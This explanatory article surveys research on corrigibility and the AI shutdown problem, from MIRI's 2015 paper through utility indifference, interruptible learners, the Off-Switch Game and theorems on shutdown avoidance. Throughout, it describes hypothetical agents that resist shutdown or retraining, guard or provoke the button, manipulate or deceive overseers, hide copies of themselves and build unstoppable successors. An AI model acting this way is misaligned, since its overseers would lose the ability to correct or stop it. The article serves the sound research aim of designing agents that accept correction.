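# MIRI's Corrigibility Program and the Shutdown Problem

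## The shutdown problem and the 2015 paper

Some AI safety researchers want advanced AI systems to be corrigible. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, change it or shut it down, and it does not deceive or manipulate them. The shutdown problem, a small test case for corrigibility, is to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise does its job.

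*Corrigibility* (2015) brought both ideas into the research literature. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He soon came to think that such a system would not share human values by default, and from 2013 to 2018 the institute's research concentrated on the mathematics of that problem. MIRI now believes the problem will not be solved in time and calls for a halt to AI development.

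MIRI released the 2015 paper on 18 October 2014 in an announcement, *New paper* (2014), ahead of a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin the following January. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, had suggested the word "corrigibility" in a Facebook thread in May 2014 for a concept that people at MIRI were already discussing.

### Why an agent might resist shutdown

The agents in the paper are expected utility maximisers. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. For example, it would choose a guaranteed 6 over an even chance of 10 or 0, which totals 5.

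Survival is not part of this recipe, but it tends to become a goal anyway. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2016) gave the example of a machine that aims to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is one such goal. Another is keeping one's present goals, since an agent that still has them tomorrow will do more to achieve them than an agent with new ones. Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than self-preservation for software, which can copy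 itself and change bodies.

Goal preservation makes a faulty AI harder to fix. Suppose the programmers meant to build an agent that maximises one function but mistakenly built one that maximises another. The agent may be clever enough to discover the mistake, but it still judges the proposed repair by its current function, and by that measure the repair looks like a loss. It therefore has an incentive to prevent the repair or to hide the need for one.

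Researchers dispute how far this carries over to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines: that some means would help with many goals, and that agents will pursue those means. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. An AI system with several goals might accept shutdown for similar reasons. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis as applied to power, but doubts how much it predicts about an agent whose final goals are unknown. These are good objections to the claim that most advanced systems will resist shutdown. They have less force against the 2015 paper's mathematics, which assumes a maximiser and concerns what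 utility function would leave it with no reason to resist.

### Four requirements and two rejected fixes

Soares and colleagues require at least four things of a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds subsystems or modifies itself, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues considered a failure to produce corrigible agents sufficient reason to give up on a project.

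Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalizing an agent for deception, for blocking the shutdown button, or for building helpers without buttons, because penalties leave the original incentive in place. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers will search for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if it finds none, the designers have still built an agent that looks for ways to mislead them. The paper compares this to a toaster that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

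Another shortcut is to leave the agent unsure of its own goals, so that it has something to learn from people. But the programmers must still specify how evidence resolves that uncertainty, and they may get that wrong. In the paper's deliberately crude example, the agent is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whatever that turns out to involve. It will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

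Uncertainty about its values can even discourage an agent from asking its programmer about them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015), a companion paper at the same workshop, describes an agent that thinks it equally likely that its proper values count cakes baked or deaths caused. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it predicts that its programmer would answer "cake" if asked. Asking would therefore lead to one cake and a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, both possibilities remain equally likely, and causing three deaths has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent does not ask. Armstrong derives a condition on the agent's beliefs that removes this incentive, but concedes that it is unclear how to design an agent that meets it.

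### The model

A simple program is easy to stop with a button, but corrigibility becomes a problem once an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, guarding the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, explains why adding a shutdown routine to the code isn't enough. If the rest of the code still searches for ways to make paperclips, and the agent can edit itself, it will find that deleting the routine leads to more paperclips, so the reason to stop has to be part of the utility function.

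Soares and colleagues model this in three steps. The agent takes an action, a1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. It chooses a1 knowing what it will do at the last step.

The designers have two utility functions to work with. U_N, for normal work, is a first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not trust it. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five desiderata:

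1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, leaves the third item out of a revised definition because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues were thinking of an agent that expects a high payoff from shutdown but cannot reach the button, and so might do harm on purpose until its programmers press it.

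### Why simply joining the two functions fails

The natural first attempt is to let U equal U_N if the shutdown button is not pressed and U_S if it is. Let c be the utility that U_S assigns to shutting down. An agent maximizing U_S alone would act the same way for any c that makes shutting down better than continuing. Once U_S is combined with U_N on a single scale, the size of c matters a great deal.

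Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, and carries a 0.5 chance of a press. The agent could instead block the button, which takes effort and so lowers the value of its work to 9, but reduces the chance of a press to 0.1. It could also provoke a press, which also lowers the value to 9 but raises the chance to 0.9. The table gives the expected utility of each action in general and for three values of c.

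| First action | Expected utility | c = 5 | c = 9 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Block the button | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Cause a press | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c | 5.4 | 9.0 | 11.7 |

If the utility of shutdown is below 7.75, the agent blocks the button. If it is above 10.25, the agent causes the press. Theorem 1 establishes that such a lower threshold exists for any action that makes a press less likely at some loss of U_N, and the proof gives a formula for it. Here the threshold is 9 − (0.5 × 1) / 0.4 = 7.75, where 9 is the value of the blocking action, 0.5 is the chance of no press under the default, 1 is the value lost by blocking, and 0.4 is the increase in the chance of no press. Theorem 2 establishes the corresponding upper threshold for actions that make a press more likely.

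Between the two thresholds, the agent does not interfere, but only because interference carries a penalty. If the penalties for blocking and provoking were each 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. With no penalty, only a payoff of exactly 10 works, which is what the agent can get by carrying on. Soares and colleagues propose setting c to that figure in the simple model. In a more realistic setting, the designers do not know the figure in advance, and it changes over time. An agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery has much more to lose from a shutdown than before.

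### Utility indifference

Armstrong had already described a technique for keeping the balance in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would simply take control of the guard, the detonator or the explosives before it defected. If it cared equally about exploding and surviving, it would not need to do this, and the explosives would still work when the guard needed them.

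To produce that indifference, Armstrong makes the explosion depend on a chance event X, ideally a quantum measurement, which almost always comes out as 1 and sets off the charge. The method sorts possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within each group, every world with X = 1 has its utility u changed to

u − U(E1) + U(E0)

where U(E1) is the group's average utility when X = 1 and U(E0) its average when X = 0. The two averages are now equal, and Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X do not depend on the probability of an explosion. The designers can do this without understanding u. They also avoid feeding the AI a false belief that the detonator will never work, a step that Armstrong considered unpredictable in a potential superintelligence. Armstrong conceded that an indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button either, and might dismantle it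 for raw materials.

Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to their three-step model. If no press comes, U equals U_N. If one does, U equals U_S plus a correcting term that depends on the agent's first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

E is the expected value given the action a1 and the case after the bar. The first part of f is a bonus that, after a press, gives the agent all the utility it would have expected from normal work, so it loses nothing and has no reason to prevent the press. The second part is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects under U_S, which removes any reason to cause a press. Because f depends on the agent's prospects, a lottery win also raises the bonus.

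If shutdown has utility 0 in the worked example, the correction is 10 for the default action and 9 for blocking. The default then scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, while blocking scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9. The probability of a button press no longer affects the comparison.

Three theorems describe how the resulting agent behaves. After observing a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as a U_S maximiser would, because f depends only on a1, which has already been taken, and so adds the same amount to every remaining option (Theorem 3). The agent ranks first actions only by E[U_N | not pressed; a1], and will not give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely (Theorem 4). Therefore, before the observation, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes no press will come, and it continues to act like a U_N maximiser if none comes (Theorem 5).

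### Successors that ignore the button

An agent that has no incentive to change the chance of the shutdown button being pressed also has no incentive to do things that matter only after a press. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a construction project. The agent is about to write software to run the heavy machinery, and with a little extra work it could make the machines stop safely whenever someone presses the button. It will not do the extra work, even if U_S includes a severe penalty for machinery that keeps running.

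An invented example shows why. Writing the halting code is worth 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S. Omitting it saves a moment, worth 10.01 under U_N, but risks a disaster after the shutdown button is pressed, worth −1000 under U_S. The compensation term f for omitting the code is then 10.01 + 1000 = 1010.01. After a press, the agent gets −1000 + 1010.01 = 10.01, which is more than the 10 it would get if it had written the code. A worse disaster would only increase f. Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent takes the option with the higher U_N, however small the gain and however large the loss under U_S, so Desideratum 4 fails completely.

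Accounts differ on whether Armstrong's version has this fault. Soares and colleagues say it doesn't, but that it still leads to bad gambles. Armstrong treats the loss of shutdown behaviour in subagents as a problem for the indifference approach that a small change might fix. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with an argument against the 2010 proposal as well, and traces the flaw to the minus sign in front of a utility function, which rewards an agent for damaging its own shutdown behaviour.

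### Managing the news

Theorem 5 has an odd consequence. An agent that plans as though the shutdown button will not be pressed ignores all the cases in which it is pressed, so the agent can improve its own estimate of its prospects by moving bad outcomes into those cases.

In the paper's example, the agent is waiting for a coin toss. U_N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails, so if the agent only watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed; a1] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts down with a compensation calculated as if the coin had landed heads. This violates desideratum 3. The same reasoning violates desideratum 2, because an agent that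 finds an arm set to press the button on heads will remove it.

The example with the coin and the arm is fairly harmless, but the preferred outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely, so the agent may take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless it wins. If it cannot reach its shutdown button, it may commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointment so that the programmers press the button. If it expects people to shut it down after news it considers very good, it has an incentive to change those people.

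A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a LessWrong post, raised much the same trick against Armstrong's original scheme. The commenter proposed playing the lottery and arranging to die if the ticket lost; indifference would then seem to credit the player with the winnings either way. Armstrong replied that the correction compares only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time X occurs, the ticket has lost in all of them, so there are no winnings to credit. The commenter agreed. The 2015 version lacks this protection because it averages over all the unpressed cases at once, and because the press is an ordinary event that the agent can tie to the coin. However, to get Armstrong's protection, the designers need a chance event whose outcome the agent cannot influence.

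### The authors' verdict

Soares and colleagues thought that news management might be fixable, perhaps by replacing conditional probabilities with counterfactual reasoning, but left that to later work. The indifference to successors looked harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for lost utility.

Soares and colleagues also came to doubt their own list of desiderata. Desideratum 5 seems to require the agent to behave exactly like a U_N maximiser before the shutdown button is pressed, but a true U_N maximiser would leave out the halting code to gain the extra 0.01. The agent would then fail to preserve its shutdown behaviour, which desideratum 4 requires. Some trade-off between the two is necessary, and the paper doesn't specify how to make it. Giving shutdown absolute priority would be no better, because the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking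 that it could still shut down. They suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S of this kind would meet all five desiderata. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later proved a related impossibility result for agents that maximise a single reward signal.

Even with a perfect way to combine the utility functions, U_S would still have to be defined. For a program on one computer that has barely affected the outside world, shutting down might mean saving its state to disk and cutting the power. An agent halfway through constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling its machinery at once, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days after the order to stop. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, adds that the definition must rule out an agent that suspends itself after hiding a copy elsewhere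 to finish the job, or that converts all the matter in the universe into safeguards against being switched on again.

Soares and colleagues modelled a shutdown button because they wanted a problem small enough to solve, and they did not expect anyone to fit the button to a real machine. They reported that they had not solved the problem. They wrote that further progress might mean giving up utility maximisation altogether, and they did not know what could replace it.

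## Later designs: interruptible learners, counterfactual goals and uncertain agents

In a 2014 LessWrong discussion of the corrigibility paper, Soares proposed using counterfactuals to fix the news-management problem, after two readers had posted similar ideas.

### Intervening on the button

The indifferent agent in the coin example counts only the cases in which the button stays unpressed, and its arm limits those to heads. A causal intervention, written do(not pressed), avoids this selection. The agent imagines an outside force holding the button in the unpressed position and leaves alone everything the button doesn't influence, including the coin. Soares's formula is:

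- with no press, U = U_N + E[U_S | do(pressed)]
- after a press, U = U_S + E[U_N | do(not pressed)]

Heads is again worth 10 and tails 0, and U_S is 0 throughout. If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent receives what U_N would have given it with the button unpressed, which is 0 because the coin would still show tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and any effort spent on building makes it worse than watching.

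The calculation works only if the agent holds the coin's result fixed while it imagines the other button position. If it instead reasons from what it knew before the toss, it counts a value of 5 after tails. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and the agent builds it. The two readers' versions held the observation fixed. A fuller version that Soares gave later in the discussion averaged over the possible observations, which restores the incentive.

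The formula also gives the agent a reason to build successors that stop. The total includes both U_N and U_S whatever happens to the button, so the agent has to weigh both when it picks its first action. In the earlier halting-code example, writing the code now scores 10 + 0 = 10, and omitting it scores 10.01 − 1000 = −989.99. However, the agent only partly meets desideratum 5, since it no longer does exactly what a U_N maximiser would. The scale of U_S matters too. One reader pictured an AI that decides it must take over the world to save it, and judges that making its army of subagents stoppable isn't worth the risk of failure.

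Soares thought, without much confidence, that the formula met all five desiderata, but another reader soon found that it left the agent open to blackmail. Suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and someone offers the agent 2 units of U_N if the button stays unpressed, in exchange for 1 unit now. The agent will never receive the 2 units, but it accepts because it values the deal in the imagined case where the button isn't pressed, which nets −1 + 2 = 1. Soares agreed that this was a flaw. Designers might make the agent assume that nobody can base an offer on the variable it intervenes on, but Soares expected that to be very hard to set up.

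### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) extended utility indifference from the 2015 paper's three-step setting to agents that act over long periods. Its running example is an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. It always earns 1 for an electric car. Without lobbying, people press the button after six time steps. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Delaying the press by one step gains the agent 10, because ten petrol cars earn 20 and ten electric cars earn 10, while a step of lobbying forfeits only the 2 from one petrol car. In simulation, the unmodified agent used whatever lobbying power it had to delay the press.

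Holtman could stop the lobbying by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. This is the balancing problem from the 2015 paper, and Holtman's safety layer deals with it by having the agent compute the balancing reward itself when the button is pressed. In later work Holtman described these agents as maximising utility in a pretend model of the world, an approach similar to Soares's intervention.

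Holtman proves that the layer meets all five desiderata and that the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of it. The proofs cover a large class of "non-hostile" universes. In hostile ones, something may be strong enough to break the safety features, and how an agent should behave after a successful attack is an open question. The simulated agent also knows its toy world perfectly and has nothing to learn. Holtman later found a case in which an agent meets all five desiderata but is still less corrigible than people would like, so the desiderata may be too weak.

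### Two subagents with a veto each

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) split the agent into two subagents. One maximises the utility of normal work under do(unpressed), a hypothetical intervention that leaves the shutdown button unpressed, and the other maximises the utility of shutdown under do(pressed). Both must agree to each action, or the system takes a default action.

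If the two subagents bargain over a plan that covers both cases, the working subagent can leave what happens after a press to the shutdown subagent, because it gives no weight to that part. This should satisfy desideratum 1. The shutdown subagent has a reason to veto machinery that would keep running, which helps with desideratum 4. Wentworth and Lorell claim that the system will not try to manipulate the button, because neither subagent supposes that anything in the world affects it.

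A.H. (2024) argued in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* that bargaining alone fails. Wentworth replied that the design also needs its suppositions, the do() operations, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

A subagent that plans as if the button could never be pressed will bet any amount of its own resources that it won't be, and the other subagent may have no reason to object. One critic considered these bad bets a loss of capability that a solution to the shutdown problem should avoid. Another commenter doubted that the design is safe at all, since both subagents might prefer to kill people quickly for reasons unrelated to the button. The vetoes also don't determine how much the system pursues each goal. Someone still has to decide how much bargaining power each subagent gets, which directly affects desideratum 5.

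Some causal designs may make an AI ignore the people it should obey. A commenter on *Stop button towards a causal solution* imagined an AI that responds to a wish for shutdown only if an outside intervention produced that wish. People see the AI preparing to kill everyone and want to stop it. Because their wish comes from what they saw and not from an intervention, the AI disregards it and locks the doors to the button. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, written by the proposer of one such design, still says the approach could work for a stop button, but concedes that Soares raised a strong challenge to using it for anything more.

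### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) lets an agent refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty, but rewards it for accepting. The reward for each action is the agent's own prediction of what that action would achieve if the agent refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward, so it has no incentive to protect its goal.

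Suppose walking straight to a target is worth 10 to an agent that refuses shutdown, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal lowers this to 9. With a bonus of 0.1, walking straight and accepting shutdown yields 10.1, while the detour yields at most 9.1. Hudson claims that the basic method satisfies desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5. An extension covers desideratum 4, assuming the designers can identify the actions that create incorrigible agents. The method also requires every way of blocking a change to leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since the reward gives it no reason to avoid one that doesn't.

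Hudson tested the idea in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of tiles. In one, an agent on its way to a target had to cross tiles that might send a shutdown signal through an authorised or unauthorised channel, and it could press buttons to disable either kind of signal. The transformed agent usually disabled only the unauthorised signals, as intended, while agents with ordinary rewards, extra rewards for updates, or a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did. In a second gridworld, agents earned rewards for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, although agents given large rewards for accepting the change did about as well.

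### Learners that ignore interruptions

Another line of work concerns what an agent learns when people stop it during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

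Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with another policy, such as "stop moving". A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The learner must keep trying every action, so the probability that an interruption takes effect has to start below 1 and rise towards 1 during training.

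Two standard algorithms differ on this. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, each moves its old estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q available in s′
- Sarsa: r + γ × the Q of the action the agent actually takes in s′

In an example from the paper, γ, the discount on future reward, is 0.5. One course of action gives a reward of 1 per step, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Another gives 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. The first course leads to a place where operators sometimes force the agent to take an action worth 0. If they do so at least half the time, the actual value of the first course falls below 1.75. Sarsa's estimates include the forced actions, so it learns to choose the second course, where nobody interrupts the agent. Q-learning's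 estimates use the best action the agent could have taken, so it still values the first course at 2.

Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to update on an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced action, when an operator takes over. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a test for the problem, in which one tile stops the agent half the time and a button disables that tile. It listed both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as unsafe without modification. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every such algorithm had an easy fix.

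These results don't carry over to a planner that knows about the button and can foresee someone pressing it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats the property as a subproblem of corrigibility, which is to keep an agent from learning from past interruptions to avoid future ones. Orseau and Armstrong extend their proof to an idealised agent that plans, but it plans as though no interruption will come, much as the indifferent agent of 2015 does. It therefore has no reason to leave its work in a safe state or to build successors that stop, so the proof does not address desideratum 4. Orseau and Armstrong say that interruptions announced in advance, which an agent should prepare for, may need a completely different solution.

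### The Off-Switch Game

The designs described so far try to ensure that the agent loses nothing when its shutdown button is pressed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the agent a positive reason to leave the switch alone. The robot in the game aims to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

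Suppose the robot's planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 3 by keeping its off switch working, because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

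If the human chooses wrongly 40% of the time, a good action goes ahead 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 3, which is less than the robot gets by acting alone. With these payoffs, a robot inclined to act should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own probability of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
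|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that robots should sometimes overrule people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because that would make it less useful.

The game gives the robot reasons to obey a button press and to leave the button alone, but both reasons depend on the robot's uncertainty and its opinion of the human. The game has no separate U_N and no successors, so desiderata 4 and 5 don't really arise. The human is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

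### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky developed this weakness into a general objection. *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several utility functions is right and believes that people know. If its programmers try to switch it off, it might let them, since they would go on to pursue the right function. But it would do better to stay on, study people until it learns which function is right, and then pursue that function more effectively than they could.

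In the game above, suppose the robot could disable its switch and find out, without losing any payoff, whether the action is good. It would then act only when the action is good, which is worth 7, compared with 6 for deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time.

Once the AI has learned all it expects to learn, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and behaves as if it had a fixed goal. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Making the AI believe that it can't learn from people doesn't help, because their knowledge was its reason for deferring to them.

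This matters only if the AI ends up with the wrong goal, which can happen even when it has learned everything it has reason to learn. In the 2015 paper, for example, an AI drugs people to keep them satisfied.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an ordinary programming error could produce such a case. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the Off-Switch Game. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. This harms the human in 5% of all cases, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the gains in the other cases can offset.

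Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. Hard-coding obedience raises the human's expected value to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which people can give the instruction. When the robot can avoid them, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robot shut down too. A simple version of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the designers getting all of the robot's beliefs and values right.

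Stuart Russell, a co-author of the Off-Switch Game who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, answered Yudkowsky in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that a properly designed AI would start with a broad range of hypotheses about what people want and narrow them gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission as it did so. It could become sure of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better hypothesis a probability of zero. If they had excluded the exact truth but included something 99.9% as good, people would probably still do far better than on their own. The AI would also ask before staying on to observe, unless doing so was certain to be harmless.

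Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop asking before it is certain, once it expects further evidence not to be worth gathering. He thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write down would leave the AI far from human values at that point. Russell's reply is convincing for an AI whose hypotheses include something close to the truth and which interprets human behaviour correctly. Carey's robot fails that condition because of a single wrong sign. Yudkowsky added that even if a learning rule worked, people would have no need to switch off the resulting AI, and the AI still would not let them edit the rule.

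## Theorems on shutdown and agents with incomplete preferences

The 2015 paper showed that particular ways of combining two utility functions fail. Later theorems cover much wider classes of agent. Each theorem depends on assumptions, and a designer can ask which to drop.

### Correction and the axioms of rational preference

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner tried to formalise Yudkowsky's claim that it is very hard for a consistent utility function to make an agent accept shutdown without also giving it a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. "Consistent" here means satisfying the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The agent prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent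 prefers (independence). Given three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

Turner's agent acts for ten steps and gets a reward at the end that depends on where it finishes: A, B or C. Unless it interferes, its designers correct it at the start, and its new policy takes it to A. It can instead disable the correction and go to any of the three places. If the reward also depends on whether the designers corrected it, there are four possible endings: A with correction, or A, B or C without. For any four rewards, accepting correction is the single best choice in at most a quarter of the possible ways to assign them to the endings. With 99 places instead of three, the fraction is at most 1 in 100.

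The bound comes from theorems on power-seeking that Turner and four colleagues published in 2021. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policy for most reward functions tends to keep more outcomes within reach, because the best outcome is more likely to be in a large group than in a small one. Shutdown leaves only one outcome, so these policies tend to avoid it.

The conflict with the axioms appears when designers want to be able to send the agent to whichever of A, B or C they later choose. An agent that cares only about the place can't strictly prefer to accept all three corrections, since it would then have to prefer each place to itself. It can tolerate them all only if it values all three places equally, and then it has no reason to do anything. An agent that also cares about correction can rank every corrected ending above every uncorrected one. But if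 nobody plans to correct it, it will manipulate people until they do. Its ranking of endings is the same in every environment, so it can't favour correction only when people want to correct it.

A reward that depends on how the environment works can avoid this. Turner's example is attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various other goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch greatly changes that ability, so the agent receives a large penalty. Turner found that the method works only in a fairly narrow range of situations and did not consider it a solution.

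Turner later warned that the analysis treats a reward function as the agent's goal, which Turner now regards as a damaging misconception. During training, reward determines how strongly each example changes the network, and the resulting network need not have reward as its goal. The mathematics still applies to an agent that maximises a fixed function of final outcomes, but it doesn't show how often training will produce agents that resist correction, because counting reward functions doesn't measure what networks tend to learn.

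Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the argument to trained agents. They assume that the agent learns a reward function that fits everything it met in training. In a new situation, it can then either shut down or go to a state that it can keep revisiting. Suppose its reward function favours shutdown. Swapping the rewards of those two states gives a function that favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about later rewards, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. Training covered neither state, so both functions fit the training equally well. Each additional state that the agent can revisit adds another function that favours staying on.

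Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one, and current AI models carry lessons over to new cases in a similar way. This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't address the worry, which Thorstad accepts, that training may include too few shutdown requests.

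### Thornley's three theorems

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley published three theorems about an agent's preferences, which apply regardless of how the agent acquired those preferences. An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions, so Thornley uses the theorems to search for ways to design such an agent.

The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change the chance of a press but not what follows in either case. By the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one. The proof assumes that the agent:

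- thinks at least one step ahead
- has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available
- prefers better odds of getting what it prefers
- doesn't mind swapping one prospect for another that it likes equally well
- doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button

The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. Its key assumption is that the agent's preferences are complete. If such an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, any improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer the long run.

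The third theorem says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a later press of its shutdown button. Suppose an agent will receive 10 units of reward in the next step if it is still running, and can reduce the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. If it values reward in the next step at 90% of present reward, it will give up as much as 0.4 × 10 × 0.9 = 3.6 units to do so. At 10%, it will give up only 0.4. But the less patient agent would also refuse to give up 1 unit now to gain 5 in the next step, because it values those 5 at only 0.5. Making an agent impatient enough to leave its shutdown button alone can therefore make it useless for long-term work.

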